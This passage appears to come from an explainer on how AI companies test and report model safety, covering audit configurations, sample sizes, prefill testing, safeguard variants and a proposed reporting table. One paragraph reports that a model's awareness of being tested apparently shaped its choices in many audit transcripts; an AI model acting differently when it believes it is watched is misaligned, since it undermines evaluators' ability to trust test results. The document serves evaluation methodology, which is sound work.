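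The investigator can try many configurations by writing a system prompt that includes, for example, a personality, a list of memories or a statement that the user is 15. But the published figures count scenarios and sessions, so they don't show how many sessions included any of these. If 1 percent of the sessions, or 23, used a memory profile and all of them went well, the failure rate with a memory profile could still be as high as 12 percent.

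Anthropic could cover the settings more systematically by assigning them to sessions in advance. Dividing 2,300 sessions evenly among the 32 configurations would give each about 72, enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in about 4 percent of sessions. The investigator could still choose what to say, and could restart a failed conversation under the default settings to see whether the failure depended on the configuration.

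Some audit sessions may test situations that users of an ordinary chat app can't create. For example, the investigator can write part of the model's reply and let the model continue from there. A failure found this way may still reveal a real weakness, but it shouldn't count toward the app's failure rate without a further test.

Models may also behave differently during an audit because they recognize that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that this awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Adding more system prompts to the audit wouldn't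 solve this problem.

The name of a Claude model also identifies a particular set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Testing Mythos in those areas can show what the model can do, but evaluators need to test Fable to learn what most users can get from it and how many legitimate requests it blocks.

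The product around a model can also affect tests of its ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of expert teams using Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. The teams reported significant practical problems, but Anthropic attributed these to specific products and tools, not necessarily to the model, so the same model might have done better with different software.

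### Google's reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on severe misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on *elicitation*, which means drawing out the most a model can do. OpenAI also used elicitation when it tested Instant at high effort. The approach is best suited to finding dangerous abilities.

In a report on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) says that its testing covers products that use "personal intelligence", its term for drawing on a user's own information. This suggests that Google tests some memory states, but the statement includes no failure rates or number of users. Google also lists "conditional system instructions" among its safeguards, meaning instructions that the model receives only in certain situations. A Gemini system prompt can therefore change without the user changing a setting, so testers should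 record the instructions used for each response where possible.

### What European rules ask for

The July 2025 version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign it to test for severe risks in conditions that match a model's expected context of use, including the tools and surrounding software it will have. That context could reasonably include a long user memory, but a company could also read the requirement more narrowly. The code is voluntary, although companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so a company could follow it closely without checking whether a friendly personality and a long memory together encourage emotional dependence.

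### What a report would have to state

A reader needs six facts about each test to judge its coverage:

- the exact version of the model and the date of the test
- the system prompt, or at least a description of what it told the model to do
- the personality, memory state, custom instructions, age band, reasoning effort and safeguards
- the number of conversations and responses in each configuration
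- the failures in each configuration, as well as the average
- the share of real use that the tested configurations represent

The version matters because products change quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and another update to Luna on October 29. In late September, OpenAI also added an appendix to the Astra report for dots, which are always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day can build up much more memory than a five-minute chat.

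Here is how a company might report a test of the invented assistant:

| Configurations | Share of use | Responses tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60% | 10,000 | 5 |
| 31 others, chosen to cover every pair | 15% | 31,000 | 93 |
| All the rest | 25% | 0 | unknown |

If the 31 configurations are equally popular, weighting these results by share of use gives a failure rate of about 0.1 percent for the part of real use that was tested.

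The untested quarter of use could raise that rate. If the model fails there as often as it did on average across the 31 configurations, the overall rate is 0.15 percent. But suppose one configuration produced 40 of the 93 failures in 1,000 responses. If the model fails that often in every untested configuration, the overall rate is about 1.1 percent, seven times as high. A company could publish this table without revealing anyone's conversations, and it would show readers which configurations to ask about next.
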